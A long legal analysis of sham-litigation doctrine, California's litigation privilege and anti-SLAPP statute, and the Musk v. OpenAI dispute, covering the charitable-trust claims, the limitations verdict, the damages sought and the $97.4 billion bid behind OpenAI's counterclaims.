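Suppose a developer, Alder, sues a competitor, Birch, for stealing trade secrets after Birch hires six of Alder's engineers. Alder's chief executive has emailed a colleague that he doesn't care who wins as long as Birch misses its spring launch. Birch counterclaims that the suit is a sham.

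If Alder's server logs show that one engineer copied training code the night before she left, a reasonable company could expect to win the lawsuit. Alder keeps its immunity even if she never opened the files and Alder loses. The email makes no difference, and Birch can't use its antitrust claim to search for similar ones.

Now suppose that Alder has no logs and can show only that six people changed jobs, and that it knows Birch published the disputed technique a year before hiring them. No reasonable litigant would expect to win, so the judge can turn to the email, which is strong evidence that Alder wanted the delay itself. Even after removing Alder's immunity, Birch must still prove an antitrust violation, such as an attempt to monopolise, which will be difficult if customers can switch to several other developers.

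If Alder sued every company that hired from it, Birch could also cite the pattern as evidence of a sham. The Ninth Circuit held in *USS-POSCO Industries* (1994) that courts should ask whether the plaintiff filed a series of suits as a matter of policy, without regard to merit. The unions in that case had won 15 of their 29 actions, and the court found no sham. It would be hard to show such a policy by Musk and his companies, since one of their four suits against OpenAI reached a jury and another is due to reach one.

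### California's extra protections

OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk rest mainly on state law. OpenAI alleges that his statements to the press, his posts to more than 200 million followers, a "pretextual" demand for corporate records, his lawsuits and his bid formed a single campaign. A court has to assess each part separately, because the legal protection differs. Courts have extended petitioning immunity to many claims outside antitrust, and California adds two more protections.

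The state's litigation privilege protects what people say in court cases and other official proceedings from nearly all civil claims under state law, even if they lied or acted out of malice. Otherwise, the loser of every case could sue the winner's witnesses. The privilege also covers letters sent before a lawsuit, if the sender is considering a suit seriously and in good faith. The main exception is a claim for malicious prosecution. To bring one, a defendant must first win the original case, then show that the plaintiff had no probable cause and acted maliciously.

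California's anti-SLAPP statute protects public debate by letting people who are sued over it ask a judge to strike out the claim early. SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation"; a typical example is a property company suing residents who spoke against its plans at a council meeting. The judge first decides whether the claim arises from petitioning or from speech on a public issue. If it does, the party that brought it must show that the claim has at least minimal merit, and usually has to pay the other side's legal fees if it fails.

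The statute therefore lets speakers get weak claims dismissed early, whereas the litigation privilege can defeat even a strong claim. Federal courts apply the statute only to claims under state law. Under an exemption, a company generally can't use the statute to defend factual statements about its own or a rival's products in sales talk aimed at customers.

The table shows how the three protections usually apply.

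| Action | Petitioning immunity | Litigation privilege | Anti-SLAPP statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court filing | Yes, unless a sham | Yes, except against malicious prosecution | Yes |
| Letter to a regulator | Yes, unless a sham | Usually | Yes |
| Press statement | Only as part of a real effort to win government action | Usually not | Often, if on a public issue |
| Purchase offer | No | No, unless made to settle a case | Usually not, though publicity about it may count |

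Musk argued that petitioning immunity and the litigation privilege covered his letters to the attorneys general, according to MLex's *Musk moves to dismiss OpenAI counterclaims in US suit over for-profit status* (2025). But a judge ruled in August 2025 that the litigation privilege did not cover his publicity for the bid because it was too far removed from the court proceedings, according to Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025).

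### Who pays the lawyers

Each side in a US lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. Under antitrust law, however, plaintiffs who win can recover their legal fees, while defendants who win cannot.

Trade secret law is less one-sided. Under both the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act and California's statute, a judge can order a plaintiff who made a claim in bad faith to pay the defendant's reasonable legal fees. California courts generally look for both a claim with no real evidence behind it and signs that the plaintiff knew this or sued for an improper purpose. This is close to the sham test, but much easier to use. Birch could ask the judge who had just thrown out Alder's suit to award fees, without having to prove anything about monopoly.

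The difficulty with OpenAI's request for fees from xAI is that losing a suit isn't enough to show bad faith. xAI's suit failed because it alleged too little, and a company can honestly believe a claim that it can't yet support.

Federal judges can also penalise frivolous filings of any kind, but a defendant who wants such a penalty must first give the other side 21 days to withdraw the filing.

### Counting sham suits

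Nobody knows how often companies file sham suits. In *The Economics of Sham Litigation*, a staff report to the FTC, Klein (1989) tried to find out by counting accusations. He searched for federal court opinions issued before 1986 that cited the Californian trucking decision, and found 402 citations. After he removed duplicates and cases about other matters, 117 antitrust "countersuits" remained, each accusing a competitor or other business of abusing courts or similar proceedings.

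Judges dismissed 44 of the countersuits and let 73 (62%) go forward. About 63% of the companies that countersued complained of significant legal costs, and over 40% said the other side had blocked or delayed their entry or growth. Only 7% said they had been forced out of the market. Over 30% of the disputes concerned licences and other restrictions on entry, where an established firm can object cheaply and the newcomer has to justify itself.

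Klein then checked whether judges took economics into account. In 48 countersuits, the countersuing company alleged that legal action by a competitor or a conspiracy had kept it out of the market, held it back or driven it out. Of these, 37 (77%) survived a motion to dismiss, compared with 36 of the other 69 (52%). Judges seemed to notice the difference, but they still allowed about half of the countersuits in which harm to competition looked unlikely to proceed.

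Klein concluded that courts might be too lenient towards countersuits, some of which could be shams themselves. A defendant may file one just to frighten the plaintiff into settling. McAfee and Vakkur make a similar point about antitrust countersuits, which let each side offer to drop its case if the other does and give the original defendant discovery of its own.

About a dozen countersuits a year reached a published decision, with no clear rise after 1977. This count is very weak evidence of how common sham suits were. It omits companies that settled or couldn't afford to countersue, and some of those it includes were probably wrong about the suits against them. Klein relied on their allegations, which nobody had yet proved. The study predates the 1993 test, which gave companies less reason to countersue, so a similar count today might miss even more.

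### How strict the test should be

Klein preferred an economic definition of a sham, under which a suit is suspect if pR is less than c, so that the plaintiff wouldn't sue without the extra profit from harming competition. The appeals judge Richard Posner had taken a similar approach in *Grip-Pak* (1982), reasoning that even a claim with some merit could be a sham. The Supreme Court rejected that view in 1993.

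The choice of test matters for suits like the hypothetical one in the previous section, which was worth bringing only because it harmed a competitor. Posner's approach could make that suit a sham. Under the 1993 test, it is immune if its 2% chance of winning counts as realistic, but the justices never specified how high the chance must be.

A looser test would scare off some honest plaintiffs. Suppose a start-up has a 40% chance of winning $20 million from a larger rival in a suit that costs $5 million. The suit has an expected value of $3 million. But if there is also a 10% chance that, after the start-up loses, a court will wrongly call the suit a sham and award the rival $90 million in tripled damages, that adds an expected loss of $5.4 million (0.6 × 0.1 × $90 million), and the start-up won't sue. Judges would also have to work out what each plaintiff had hoped to gain, so almost any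 suit between competitors could lead to a second one about motive. Stevens, despite his doubts about the test's wording, thought that courts could presume every litigant means to harm its opponent.

Klein concedes that the strict test, by exempting every suit with some merit, also maximises the chance of protecting anticompetitive ones. Robert Bork, a judge and antitrust scholar who doubted most theories of predation, thought that predation through litigation might be common and costly to consumers.

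The strict test is probably right for antitrust claims, where a mistake can cost an honest plaintiff triple damages. Fee awards suit ordinary harassment better because the penalty is roughly what the defendant spent on lawyers. But they don't compensate the defendant for a missed launch or a lost partner, so a plaintiff with enough money may still find harassment cheap.

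## Suing over founding promises: Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk first sued OpenAI over its founding promises in February 2024. The dispute went to trial in April 2026, and he lost without a decision on whether OpenAI had broken those promises. He was both one of OpenAI's largest donors and the owner of a competing company when he sued. The record contains plenty of support both for the view that he was right about the charity and for the view that he wanted to weaken a rival.

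### How 26 claims became two

Musk first sued OpenAI and Altman on 29 February 2024, in a state court in San Francisco. He said they had broken a "founding agreement" by putting profit ahead of AI safety. Musk had to show that this agreement existed, but he had no signed contract of that name. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, and Musk withdrew it on 11 June, the day before a hearing. No judge had ruled on his claims, so he was free to sue again.

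Musk sued again on 5 August 2024, this time in federal court, and added allegations of fraud and racketeering. US racketeering law, which Congress wrote to fight organised crime, lets private plaintiffs collect triple damages, as antitrust law does. In November he expanded the complaint to 26 claims and added Microsoft as a defendant. xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, joined Musk, a donor, as a plaintiff. The new claims included antitrust claims, one of which alleged that OpenAI had pressed investors not to fund its competitors.

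Judge Gonzalez Rogers narrowed the case over the next year. In April 2025 she split it, scheduling a trial over the founding promises first and postponing the antitrust claims. In August she dismissed the racketeering claims with prejudice and, in the same order, let OpenAI pursue its counterclaims over Musk's takeover bid, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). In October, after she told Musk to choose between two overlapping claims, he dropped the one for breach of an implied contract and kept the one for unjust enrichment. He dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial.

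That left claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and a claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped with the breach.

### The failed attempt to block the restructuring

Musk asked for an injunction in November 2024 to stop OpenAI from restructuring before a court could rule on whether that was lawful. Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025. She wrote that it was "a toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, so he hadn't shown he was likely to win. She also pointed to evidence that he had once considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

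Although the judge refused the injunction, she wrote that if the donations did create a trust, the balance of equities (a comparison of what each side would suffer) "would certainly tip" towards Musk, as Fortune (2025) reported. She thought the public interest serious enough to offer a trial on this claim as early as that autumn, although she did not expect the whole case to be ready until 2027 or 2028. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who thought the judge had seemed very sympathetic to Musk on whether OpenAI was violating the public's trust.

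The trial opened on 27 April 2026, six months after OpenAI completed the restructuring. By then Musk had to ask the court to undo a completed deal, and judges are usually much more reluctant to do that than to pause a pending one.

### Briefs from people outside the case

Some people who weren't competing with anyone supported Musk in amicus briefs, which are submissions from outsiders who want a judge to consider an argument.

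In December 2024, Encode, a youth-led nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, asked to file a friend-of-the-court brief supporting Musk's request for an injunction. Encode argued that the public had a strong interest in keeping powerful AI under the control of a charity legally required to put safety and public benefit first. The following month, the FTC and the Justice Department filed a statement on the antitrust claims. It explained how the law treats shared directors and boycotts but took no position on the facts.

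Twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in April 2025 through Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor. They said OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. One of them called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about his part in making departing employees promise never to criticise the company.

These briefs are better evidence of a real grievance than anything Musk said, because Encode and the former employees had no obvious reason to want xAI to succeed. But they backed only part of his case. They wanted the nonprofit to keep control of the business, whereas Musk went on to demand enormous damages and new leaders. On 5 May 2025, less than a month after the employees' brief, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. Two attorneys general were examining the plan at the time, so the briefs may have contributed to the decision, but they can't fully explain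 it.

### Who can enforce a promise to a charity

A charitable trust requires property, a charitable purpose, and some sign that the giver meant to create a trust, but it doesn't require a formal trust document. Suppose a donor gives a hospital $1 million for medical research, and the hospital spends it on a car park. The gift had a specific purpose, so it probably created a charitable trust, which the hospital has breached. If the donor had given the money for the hospital's general purposes, there would be no trust and the hospital could build the car park.

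This suited Musk better than a contract claim because he could argue that his donations came with conditions even though he and OpenAI had never signed an agreement. He gave about $38 million by the court's count, or $44 million by other accounts. He paid $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017, and $12.7 million for office space until September 2020. He said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and would be open source, meaning it would publish its technology for others to use.

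OpenAI (2025) responded by asking for summary judgment. It argued that even if Musk was correct, he lacked standing (the legal right to bring the claim), and that there was no trust for him to enforce.

Leaving enforcement to attorneys general protects charities from harassment by people who disagree with their spending. The older version of the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the law that many American judges follow, did not let donors sue to enforce a charitable trust unless they had a special interest in it. The 2012 version explicitly lets the person who created the trust sue. OpenAI argued that California had never adopted that change.

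Gonzalez Rogers disagreed in January 2026, and *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw) gives her reasons. California's Supreme Court had decided in 1964 that people with a "special interest" in a charity could sue, because it was impractical to leave everything to the attorney general. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor sue UCLA's fundraising foundation over a professorship in heart and chest surgery that the donor had paid for, claiming the university had failed to appoint anyone qualified. She thought California courts had been moving towards the newer rule for years.

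OpenAI also objected that most of Musk's money had passed through donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund gives money to a sponsor such as Fidelity, takes a tax deduction immediately, and later recommends which charities should get the money. The sponsor owns the money and can ignore the advice. OpenAI said Musk had therefore given up any legal interest in the donations before they arrived. The judge noted that nobody could identify a case in which a sponsor had failed to pass Musk's money on to OpenAI as directed. If donors lost their right to sue by using an intermediary, she reasoned, a large share of charitable trusts would be much harder to enforce.

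OpenAI had a stronger argument on whether a trust existed. The conditions Musk said he had attached to his donations were nearly identical to OpenAI's own mission, so he may simply have given money to an organisation whose mission he liked. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune that a donor without a binding contract can't stop a nonprofit from converting. The judge held that a condition could create a trust even if it matched the charity's existing mission. Whether Musk had attached the conditions was disputed and had to be decided at trial.

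Letting donors sue seems sensible, because attorneys general have limited time and a donor knows what the charity promised. It also gives a competitor a way to attack a charity's business, but only if the competitor once gave the charity a great deal of money, which very few rivals will have done. The ruling came from a federal trial judge interpreting California law, so other courts don't have to follow it.

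Musk's other claim, unjust enrichment, was that OpenAI had broken an unwritten understanding with him but kept the benefit of his money. Courts can treat such a situation as if there had been a contract and order the defendant to give the benefit back. OpenAI objected that Musk had never expected payment. The judge answered that this would matter if Musk were seeking wages for services, but his claim concerned money he had given. Musk couldn't bring the same claim against Microsoft because he had never given it anything.

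### What the emails and notes showed

What OpenAI's leaders told Musk in 2017, and what they wrote privately, was uncomfortable evidence for OpenAI. That September, while the founders were discussing how to pay for computing power, Musk wrote that he would stop funding the organisation until they firmly committed to stay. He would support it if they wanted to remain a nonprofit; otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their start-up. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman also sent reassurances.

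Brockman's private notes show he had doubts. In September he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November, after a meeting with Musk, he wrote that they couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a for-profit company three months later "it was a lie". He also wrote of Musk that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". Days later he was considering switching to a for-profit company anyway. At the trial Brockman said his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

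In a March 2018 email, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also asked whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort to gather talent so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". The email was one reason the judge let a jury hear the claim against Microsoft.

After creating its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into it. Investors' profits had a cap, but it was above $250 billion.

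None of this proves that OpenAI breached a trust. A promise to remain a nonprofit "for now" is different from a condition on a gift, and Brockman may have been thinking aloud in his notes and changing his mind. OpenAI stayed a nonprofit for more than a year after he wrote them, and then kept the nonprofit in charge of the new subsidiary. Its lawyers said that Musk donated without conditions and that nobody had promised OpenAI would stay a nonprofit forever.

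OpenAI's best evidence was Musk's own conduct. In February 2018, the month he left the board, he proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers argued he accepted a for-profit structure as long as he controlled it. If so, he could hardly have believed that his gifts prohibited one. But Musk could reply that a donor who offers to waive a condition as part of a deal can still enforce it if no deal is reached. The judge also found evidence that he had insisted throughout the founders' 2017 discussions that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor".

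### How the deadline decided the case

The jurors never had to weigh any of this. California usually starts the clock on a plaintiff's deadline for suing when the plaintiff discovers, or has reason to discover, what the defendant did. OpenAI argued that Musk's clock had run out. The relevant dates differed because the claims had different time limits and Musk added Microsoft to the case later. The American Bazaar gives the three cut-off dates:

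| Claim | Defendants | Time limit | Too late if the clock started before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | 2 years | 5 August 2022 |
| Helping with the breach | Microsoft | 3 years | 14 November 2021 |

The record contained several moments when Musk might have realised what was happening. He testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", and he stopped his quarterly payments. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither, but when the news came out he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had exclusively licensed OpenAI's GPT-3 model, he wrote publicly that "OpenAI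 is essentially captured by Microsoft."

Musk said that OpenAI had changed gradually and hidden how far it had gone. In March 2019 Altman had told him that investors in the new subsidiary "should never expect a profit". There was no evidence that Altman had told him how high the cap was or how much the nonprofit had transferred. Musk said he understood the extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft announced another $10 billion investment. In January 2026 the judge thought his account plausible enough to leave to a jury.

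The liability phase of the trial, on whether the defendants had done anything wrong, included 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses. On 18 May the nine jurors answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that they unanimously found Musk had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021. The claim against Microsoft failed too, because Microsoft couldn't be liable for helping with a breach that Musk could no longer sue over. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and said she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

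The finding looks reasonable. Someone who publicly says Microsoft has captured a charity he helped fund has good reason to investigate, even if he doesn't know the details. But jurors don't have to explain their finding, so nobody can be sure which evidence persuaded them.

Musk's complaint that he lost on a technicality is partly fair, since the jurors didn't clear OpenAI of anything. But time limits are justified, because memories fade and other people make decisions assuming that nobody will sue. Microsoft invested another $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. If Musk had sued in 2019, a court could have considered the new structure before most of that money arrived.

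The time limit for suing works less well in a charity case than in an ordinary business dispute, because the public, which the charity is supposed to benefit, had no say in when Musk sued. The jurors considered only what Musk knew, so their finding wouldn't prevent an attorney general from bringing a similar claim.

### What Musk asked for and what he got

News reports give several figures for the damages Musk wanted. The $134 billion figure is the top of a range that starts at $79 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026) reports that C. Paul Wazzan, an economist working for Musk, calculated the range as the total OpenAI and Microsoft should pay. The range is about 2,000 to 3,500 times what Musk gave because it measures the defendants' alleged gains.

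heise's *OpenAI aims for a swift IPO* says Musk wanted OpenAI to pay $180 billion to its own nonprofit foundation. This would have been about a fifth of OpenAI's value at the time and roughly doubled the foundation's wealth. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, puts the lawsuit as a whole at $150 billion. That figure falls outside Wazzan's range, so it shouldn't be treated as a rounded version of the $134 billion.

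Musk changed his demands as the trial approached. In April 2026 he asked the court to direct any damages to OpenAI's charity and to remove Altman from its board. OpenAI complained of a "legal ambush", according to Fortune (2026).

| What Musk sought | What he got |
|---|---|
| An injunction to block the restructuring | Refused in March 2025; restructuring closed in October 2025 |
| $79 billion to $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft | Nothing |
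| Removal of Altman and Brockman | Nothing |
| An end to OpenAI's for-profit structure | Nothing |

The judge had already begun hearing evidence on remedies but stopped when the jury returned. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* quotes James Rubinowitz of Cardozo School of Law, who thought that OpenAI had won but that the suit had made the worst documents about its governance permanently public. Musk also won the January ruling on donors' right to sue, which may be more useful to other donors than it was to him.

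### A donor or a competitor

The strongest case for Musk as a donor is that nobody else was going to bring this claim. The public can't sue, California's attorney general declined to join him, and OpenAI's directors had approved the changes he objected to. Local News Matters says that the boards of the nonprofit and the company are now identical except for one person, so the first seems unlikely to overrule the second. If a charity can raise money by promising not to enrich anyone, move its staff and technology into a company, and make its president a billionaire, donors have reason to want a judge to review it. Musk could afford to sue, and he offered to give the proceeds to the charity. Any dislike of Altman is irrelevant to whether the charity got what it was owed.

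Attorneys general in California and Delaware were reviewing the restructuring and could seek changes without a trial, so the claim that nobody else would act is too strong. But in 2024 a donor could not have known what they would do.

OpenAI argues that Musk used a charity's rules to stop a competitor that was ahead of him. He founded xAI in 2023 and sued the following year, over events that had bothered him since at least 2017. He never asked a court to enforce the nonprofit's mission before he had his own AI company. In 2025 he led a group of for-profit investors trying to buy the nonprofit's assets, which is inconsistent with wanting to keep them out of investors' hands. xAI, a plaintiff in the suit, is also a for-profit company. Removing OpenAI's two leaders and dismantling its structure before it could sell shares to the public would have helped every other AI developer. William Savitt,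 OpenAI's lead lawyer, called the suit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor" after the verdict, according to Daily Journal.

Musk's delay therefore defeated his claims, and it is also the best evidence that he sued because of the competition. He said the true scale of the change became clear only in 2023. That would answer both points, but the jurors didn't accept it.

As an investment, though, the lawsuit looks rather bad. In the earlier formula, V = pR + bH − c, Musk gave up R, his financial remedy, when he offered the damages to charity. That left bH, the gain from harming OpenAI. xAI was probably in a poor position to collect it, because many customers who left OpenAI would have gone to Google or Anthropic, which weren't sharing the legal costs. The lawsuit makes more sense if Musk cared about the charity, about beating Altman, or both. His offer to give away the damages doesn't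 show which motive he had, because removing Altman would have satisfied either one.

A judge who had read the emails and Brockman's notes refused to end the case before trial, so it would be very hard to call the charitable trust claim objectively baseless. The claim would keep its petitioning immunity even if someone proved that Musk wanted only to hurt OpenAI.

### The appeal and the claims still waiting

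Musk said the day after the verdict that he would appeal because the outcome created "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as "a fig leaf". His complaint about precedent is hard to reconcile with her rulings, because she never decided that OpenAI's conduct was lawful, and her January order made it easier for donors to sue charities.

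Musk's appeal will be difficult. Appeals courts reconsider questions of law from scratch, but they rarely overturn a finding of fact that has reasonable evidence behind it. The date when Musk knew enough to sue is mainly a question of fact, and the judge suggested that this would make an appeal tricky, according to DW. Musk would have a better chance if he found a legal mistake, for example in how she told the jurors to decide when the limitations period began.

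Musk may also have to wait to appeal, because a losing party normally cannot do so until the trial court has dealt with every claim, and much of this case is unfinished. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, said he would ask the judge for permission to appeal immediately. A week after the verdict, Musk's lawyers were preparing both an appeal and a possible second phase of the case, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). In early December 2026 it was unclear whether Musk had formally filed the appeal. The Decoder's headline says that he "appeals", but the article describes only his announcement on X.

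The second phase would cover the remaining claims by Musk and xAI and two counterclaims by OpenAI. According to the January order on FindLaw, the claims by Musk and xAI include conspiracy to restrain trade, monopolisation, exclusive dealing, unlawful acquisitions, unfair competition and false advertising. OpenAI's counterclaims are for unfair competition and for interfering with its business relationships. None of these depends on whether Musk's donations created a trust, and the jury's finding about his delay doesn't resolve them.

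## Bidding for a rival: the $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI

On 10 February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit, including its control of the business that makes ChatGPT. The board refused four days later. OpenAI's two counterclaims against Musk are about this offer. OpenAI says that he never meant to buy anything and that the offer harmed the company anyway.

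### How an offer can hurt a company that refuses it

Making a non-binding offer takes only a letter, so it is much cheaper than suing, which can involve years of lawyers' fees. In the earlier formula, V = pR + bH − c, p is now the chance that the target accepts and R is what the purchase would be worth to the bidder. Even if p is almost zero, the cost c is so small that bH, the bidder's gain from the harm to the target, can exceed c.

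Some of that harm could happen to any company. Directors have to hire advisers and consider the offer properly. Investors who were about to put money in may wait to see who will be in charge, and employees who dislike the bidder may look for other jobs.

OpenAI was also vulnerable because a charity controlled it. A charity's directors must get fair value for its assets, and an attorney general can object if they don't. Under OpenAI's planned restructuring, the nonprofit would exchange its rights over the capped-profit company for shares in a new one. The more shares the nonprofit received, the fewer would be left for Microsoft, other investors and employees. Nobody knew what the nonprofit's rights were worth because they had never been traded.

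A public cash offer gives those rights a dollar value. Suppose the company is worth $300 billion and the board plans to give the nonprofit 25% of it, worth $75 billion. An attorney general could ask why the nonprofit should accept $75 billion when Musk has offered $97.4 billion. To match the offer, the board would have to give the nonprofit about 32% of the company ($97.4 billion divided by $300 billion). The extra $22.4 billion would come from the other shareholders.

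The implied stake depends heavily on the value of the whole company. TechFinitive's *Musk vs Altman* reports that OpenAI was valued at $157 billion in its autumn 2024 funding round and at around double that in later talks. OpenAI's value had reached $500 billion by its October 2025 restructuring, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

| Value of the whole company | Stake worth $97.4 billion | Value of a 25% stake |
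|---|---|---|
| $157 billion (autumn 2024) | 62% | $39 billion |
| $300 billion (roughly the talks before the bid) | 32% | $75 billion |
| $500 billion (October 2025) | 19% | $125 billion |

Before the bid, OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit a 25% stake, worth around $40 billion at the autumn 2024 valuation, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Xataka On. Musk's offer was nearly two and a half times that. It would have mattered a great deal as a minimum price for the nonprofit's stake if OpenAI had closed the deal in spring 2025, but by October 2025, when the nonprofit received 26%, that stake was worth $130 billion at the new valuation, well above Musk's offer.

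The comparison is a bit unfair to OpenAI, because Musk was offering to buy control as well as a share of the profits, and buyers normally pay extra for control. His price was a reasonable yardstick for the original plan, in which the nonprofit would have given up control. After OpenAI decided in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge, the plan no longer transferred the control Musk had offered to pay for.

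### The bid

Musk made the offer at an awkward time for OpenAI. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had heard his request to block the restructuring six days earlier and hadn't yet ruled. OpenAI was raising money and talking to both attorneys general. Investors in its recent funding rounds had insisted on terms that let them withdraw commitments, or reclaim their money with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its structure. Any delay to the restructuring therefore put funding at risk.

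The four-page letter of intent offered $97.375 billion, which the buyers expected to pay entirely in cash. Mathews reported in *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline* (2025) that the deal would not depend on outside lenders and that the final price was subject to negotiation. The buyers wanted access to OpenAI's books, records, facilities and "particular personnel". The offer would lapse on 10 May unless, before then, OpenAI agreed to a sale or declined in writing, or both sides withdrew.

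The letter named xAI and six investment firms, including Baron Capital Group and Valor Management. OpenAI says that several of the firms had large stakes in Musk's other companies, and that his lawyer gave the letter to the *Wall Street Journal* before it reached the board. The lawyer also announced that the group would match or beat any higher bid.

Musk approached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about helping to finance the purchase. OpenAI disclosed this in an August 2025 court filing, citing Musk's sworn answers. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter. Meta had asked California's attorney general to stop the restructuring two months before the bid, so it already wanted much the same outcome as Musk. Sharing the cost of a bid also reduces the free-riding that makes competitors reluctant to attack a common rival.

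Altman replied on X the same day, "No thank you but will buy twitter for $9.74 billion if you want". On 12 February Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI's board halted the conversion and stopped offering the charity's assets for sale. Otherwise, they wrote, the charity must receive "what an arms-length buyer will pay for its assets" (quoted in BNN Bloomberg, 2025), meaning a buyer with no ties to the seller.

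This left OpenAI with two difficult options. If it kept the old structure, it would struggle to raise money, and if it went ahead with the new one, it might have to give the charity more. Either outcome would suit a competitor as well as a donor who cared about the charity, so Musk's offer to withdraw doesn't show whether he was acting as a competitor or a donor.

Jordan Eth, a lawyer for OpenAI, argued that Musk's attempt to buy the nonprofit's assets contradicted his request that a court stop OpenAI from restructuring. The two positions are compatible if Musk preferred an injunction and wanted the nonprofit to receive a fair price only if the court refused one. But his plan would have moved the assets to private investors, which is what he was accusing OpenAI of doing.

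The board unanimously rejected the bid on 14 February 2025 (OpenAI's counterclaims misprint the year as 2024). Its chair, Bret Taylor, said OpenAI was "not for sale".

### Was it a sham?

OpenAI filed its counterclaims on 9 April 2025. It accused Musk and xAI of breaking California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and of interfering with its relationships with investors, employees and customers.

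The most damaging evidence in the filing is what Ron Baron, a Musk investor whose firm was named in the letter, said on CNBC. He said he had done very little work on the bid and had committed $5 million, or about 0.005% of the price. According to OpenAI, he then suggested that the point was to get "discovery" and see "behind the wall". A serious bidder gets to see the target's private finances, and the bidders requested that access in their letter. The information could be valuable to a competitor even if no sale followed.

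The rest of OpenAI's evidence is weaker. The bidders promised nearly $100 billion in cash, but their letter included no proof of financing. None of the investors had done due diligence, the detailed check of a business before a purchase, but buyers usually do most of that work after a letter of intent, when the seller gives them access to its financial records. The bidders also claimed to have relied partly on financial "projections", which OpenAI says it had never published or given to any of them. OpenAI also says the price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in a science fiction novel by Iain Banks.

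Musk's purchase of Twitter is a good reason not to treat the joke or the missing financing as strong evidence that the OpenAI bid wasn't serious. In April 2022 he offered $54.20 a share for Twitter, a figure widely read as a cannabis reference, and he disclosed his financing only a week later. Many people doubted that he was serious. He later tried to back out, but after Twitter sued him, he completed the purchase that October for about $44 billion.

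Musk's bid for OpenAI was probably somewhere between a sham and a real attempt to buy the company. He might well have completed the purchase if the board had accepted, while knowing that it almost certainly wouldn't and expecting to benefit from the refusal. OpenAI's case is simpler if he never intended to buy, but that is harder to prove.

### What harm it did

OpenAI had to spend money responding to the bid. The board commissioned legal and financial analyses, took briefings from senior employees and discussed what to do if Musk escalated. The filing doesn't give the cost, but it was almost certainly small for a company of OpenAI's size.

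The larger harms in the filing are mostly predictions. OpenAI says that the bid "may ultimately raise" its cost of capital, and that further pursuit of a valuation floor could seriously impair its mission. It alleges disruption to its relationships with employees and customers "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for facts they think are true but don't know first-hand, and gives no example of anyone leaving. It points out that Musk cut about 80% of Twitter's workforce within six months, so OpenAI's employees had a reason to worry about him.

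If Musk wanted the bid to scare off OpenAI's investors, it failed. On 31 March 2025, seven weeks after the bid and nine days before the counterclaims, OpenAI announced $40 billion in new funding at a valuation of $300 billion, about what investors had been discussing before the bid. By October, its valuation had risen to $500 billion. The bid might still have forced OpenAI to accept worse terms from investors.

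### Why the counterclaims survived

Musk asked the judge to dismiss or postpone the counterclaims. His lawyers had told the court in February that the bid was "a serious offer that would go to the charity", The Washington Times (2025) reported. In May he argued that the counterclaims targeted legally protected petitioning and speech, and that the fraud allegation rested on "circular" logic, according to Mealey's *Musk* (2025). Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* describes the petitioning as his warnings to the attorneys general about OpenAI's plans.

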